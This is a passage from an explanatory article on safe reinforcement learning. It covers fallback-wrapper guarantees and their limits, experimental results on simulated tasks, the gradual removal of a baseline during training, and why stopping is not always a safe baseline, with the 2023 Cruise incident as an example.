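Suppose the first state has a value of −100, ν is 10 and p is 0. If the next state has a value of −92, the fallback acts. If the state after that has a value of −88, the learned policy acts and the benchmark rises to −88. If a later state has a value of −80, the fallback acts, because the learned policy now needs at least −78.

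This rule uses the learned policy when performance is clearly better than before and otherwise relies mostly on the fallback, regardless of whether the state is familiar.

The main theorem is that if the fallback eventually reaches the goal from *every* state with probability at least 1 − ε, then so does the wrapped system. If no state can have a value above 0, the benchmark in the example can rise by 10 at most ten times, so the second rule can choose the learned policy at most ten times. The third rule chooses it at most p/(1 − λ) times on average, which is also finite. After the learned policy's last turn, only the fallback acts, and it reaches the goal from whatever state the system is in with probability at least 1 − ε.

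### What the wrapper's guarantee leaves out

The theorem assumes that the fallback can succeed from any state. That is reasonable for a pendulum, which can always swing up again, but not for a car 20 metres from a wall. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper doesn't detect or prevent constraint violations, and that their results don't establish collision avoidance. The 2025 paper was less careful, describing the choice of settings as a balance between performance and safety.

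The guarantee also doesn't limit how long reaching the goal can take. In the most permissive setting that Bolychev and colleagues tested in 2025 (p = 0.95, λ = 0.9999), the third rule would let the learned policy act about 9,500 times on average if an episode never ended, but the test episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps. With less well-trained policies, some runs ended before reaching the goal, and the researchers explain that the episodes were shorter than the theory required.

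Malaniya and colleagues add limits on time and distance for fallbacks that approach the goal at a known average rate. They calculate a number Δ that the system's expected distance from the goal never exceeds. The chance that the system strays further than R from it at any point in T steps is at most (T + 1)Δ/R. For a run of 1,000 steps, this bound falls to 5% only when R is about 20,000 times Δ, so it only weakly limits how far a single run might stray.

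Malaniya and colleagues ran experiments on four simulated tasks, including the treasure robot and the underwater vehicle, with 100 trials for each setting. The table gives the average total reward in a cautious setting called "Guarded". The fallback and the wrapper both reached the goal in every trial shown.

| Task | Fallback alone | Wrapper with a poorly trained policy | Wrapper with a well-trained policy |
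|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | −373 | −376 | −203 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −763 | −614 | −481 |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −1,889 | −498 |
| Treasure robot | −30 | −116 | 33 |

With well-trained policies, the wrapper earned more reward than the fallback in all four tasks, even though the fallback chose between 56% and 85% of the actions. With a poorly trained policy, the underwater vehicle always reached its goal but lost almost three times as much reward as under the fallback alone. The wrapper thus preserves the fallback's ability to reach the goal, but not its performance along the way. SPIBB instead prioritizes protecting the average return.

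Bolder settings reduced the success rate. In one, the treasure robot with a well-trained policy reached its goal in only 6 of 100 trials, though it earned slightly more reward than in the Guarded setting. The theorem still applies there, since it guarantees only that the robot would eventually arrive.

Malaniya and colleagues also added random noise to the critic, up to 200 times the size of the threshold ν. In the most cautious setting, which allows no random turns, every trial still reached the goal, although the treasure robot's average reward fell from 23 to −22. A bad critic lowers the reward but doesn't remove the guarantee. In PI-SRL, by contrast, a bad similarity measure can cause a crash. The difference comes from the wrapper's assumption that the fallback can repair any mistake.

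### Taking the fallback away

All these designs keep the fallback for as long as the system runs. In a method published in June 2026, Bolychev and colleagues use it only during training. At first, the fallback chooses most of the actions. The learner chooses when its critic predicts a clear improvement over the best value so far in the episode. Otherwise, it chooses with a probability that rises during training. The fallback stops acting after 2.7 million of the 3 million training steps.

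They compared the method with *residual* learning, in which the agent adds a learned correction to the baseline's action and so always needs the baseline, and with learning from scratch. They tested each approach with two standard learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC. The table shows how often each agent reached the goal in the last 300,000 steps, averaged over ten runs:

| Agent | Underwater vehicle (TD3, SAC) | Treasure robot (TD3, SAC) |
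|---|---|---|
| Gradual handover, baseline now removed | 99.2%, 99.5% | 94.1%, 85.1% |
| Residual learning, baseline still present | 95.6%, 99.1% | 76.2%, 66.6% |
| Learning from scratch | 76.4%, 90.3% | 31.7%, 11.0% |
| Baseline alone | 100% | 100% |

Without its fallback, the learner still usually succeeds, and it does much better than the baseline in other ways. It caught the treasure in over 99% of the robot's episodes, compared with 17% for the baseline. But it missed the goal in 6% or 15% of them, while the baseline never did. Few operators would accept that exchange if missing the goal meant a crash.

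When Bolychev and colleagues removed the baseline earlier, the underwater vehicle reached its goal less often, probably because the learner had too little experience finishing the task by itself. Giving the learner too much control at the start of training also worsened the results.

They prove a limit on what the system can lose when the baseline goes. Suppose that with the fallback, the system settles within a distance d of the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. Let D be the expected value of the largest gap between a run with the fallback and a run without it. Then for any extra distance δ, the learner alone settles within d + δ with probability at least

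1 − ε − D/δ

With ε at 0.01, D at 0.02 metres and δ at 0.2 metres, the bound is 0.89. But measuring D requires running the learner without its fallback, which is the risk the bound is meant to help judge. This is harmless in a simulator, but there one can also count the failures directly. The paper also compares independent runs, so D can be large in a random environment even if the two policies are identical.

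There is often little reason to remove a fallback that is only software. Malaniya and colleagues found that their wrapper added less than 0.2 milliseconds of computing time per step. Removal makes more sense when the fallback is a person, or when it needs equipment that the finished system won't have. The gradual handover wasn't designed as a safety method, and Bolychev and colleagues say that it neither imposes safety constraints nor guarantees that the agent will satisfy them.

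### When there is no baseline

García and Fernández concede that not every domain has a baseline that can safely demonstrate the task. Bolychev and colleagues say that for complex movement, such as controlling a humanoid robot, writing one is a hard problem in itself. They deliberately chose tasks for which they could write a baseline. Researchers who study fallbacks naturally choose such tasks, so their experiments are weak evidence of how often a baseline is available elsewhere.

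A weaker baseline may be easier to find. PI-SRL and PR-SRL both improved on a helicopter controller that sometimes crashed, but both crashed the helicopter while learning, which is acceptable only if each failure does little harm.

Another option is to learn the fallback first. Malaniya and colleagues describe Recovery RL, which trains one policy for the task and another for avoiding violations. A separate critic, initially trained on recorded violations, estimates how likely the next action is to lead to a violation. If the estimate is too high, the recovery policy takes over. This method doesn't need a ready-made baseline, but it does need existing examples of violations.

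Engineers can also train a baseline in simulation, as the researchers did for SOOPER's race car. García and Fernández warn that simulators are not always available, and that a policy that is safe in simulation may be catastrophic in the real world. SOOPER's pessimistic forecasts of harm give some protection against the second problem.

### When stopping does harm

The simplest baseline is to stop. This suits a robot arm in an empty workspace, but many systems cannot stop safely. A helicopter in flight would fall, a data centre without cooling overheats, and a patient on ECMO depends on the machine from minute to minute. In such systems, the baseline must keep doing the task at a basic level. It usually needs the same sensors and motors as the learned policy, so a fault that makes a state unfamiliar may also disable the baseline.

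Even for a car, stopping is safe only in some states. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so some automated cars try to pull over instead. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped. Staying there would have been safer, but the car then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about six metres because it had not detected that she was underneath.
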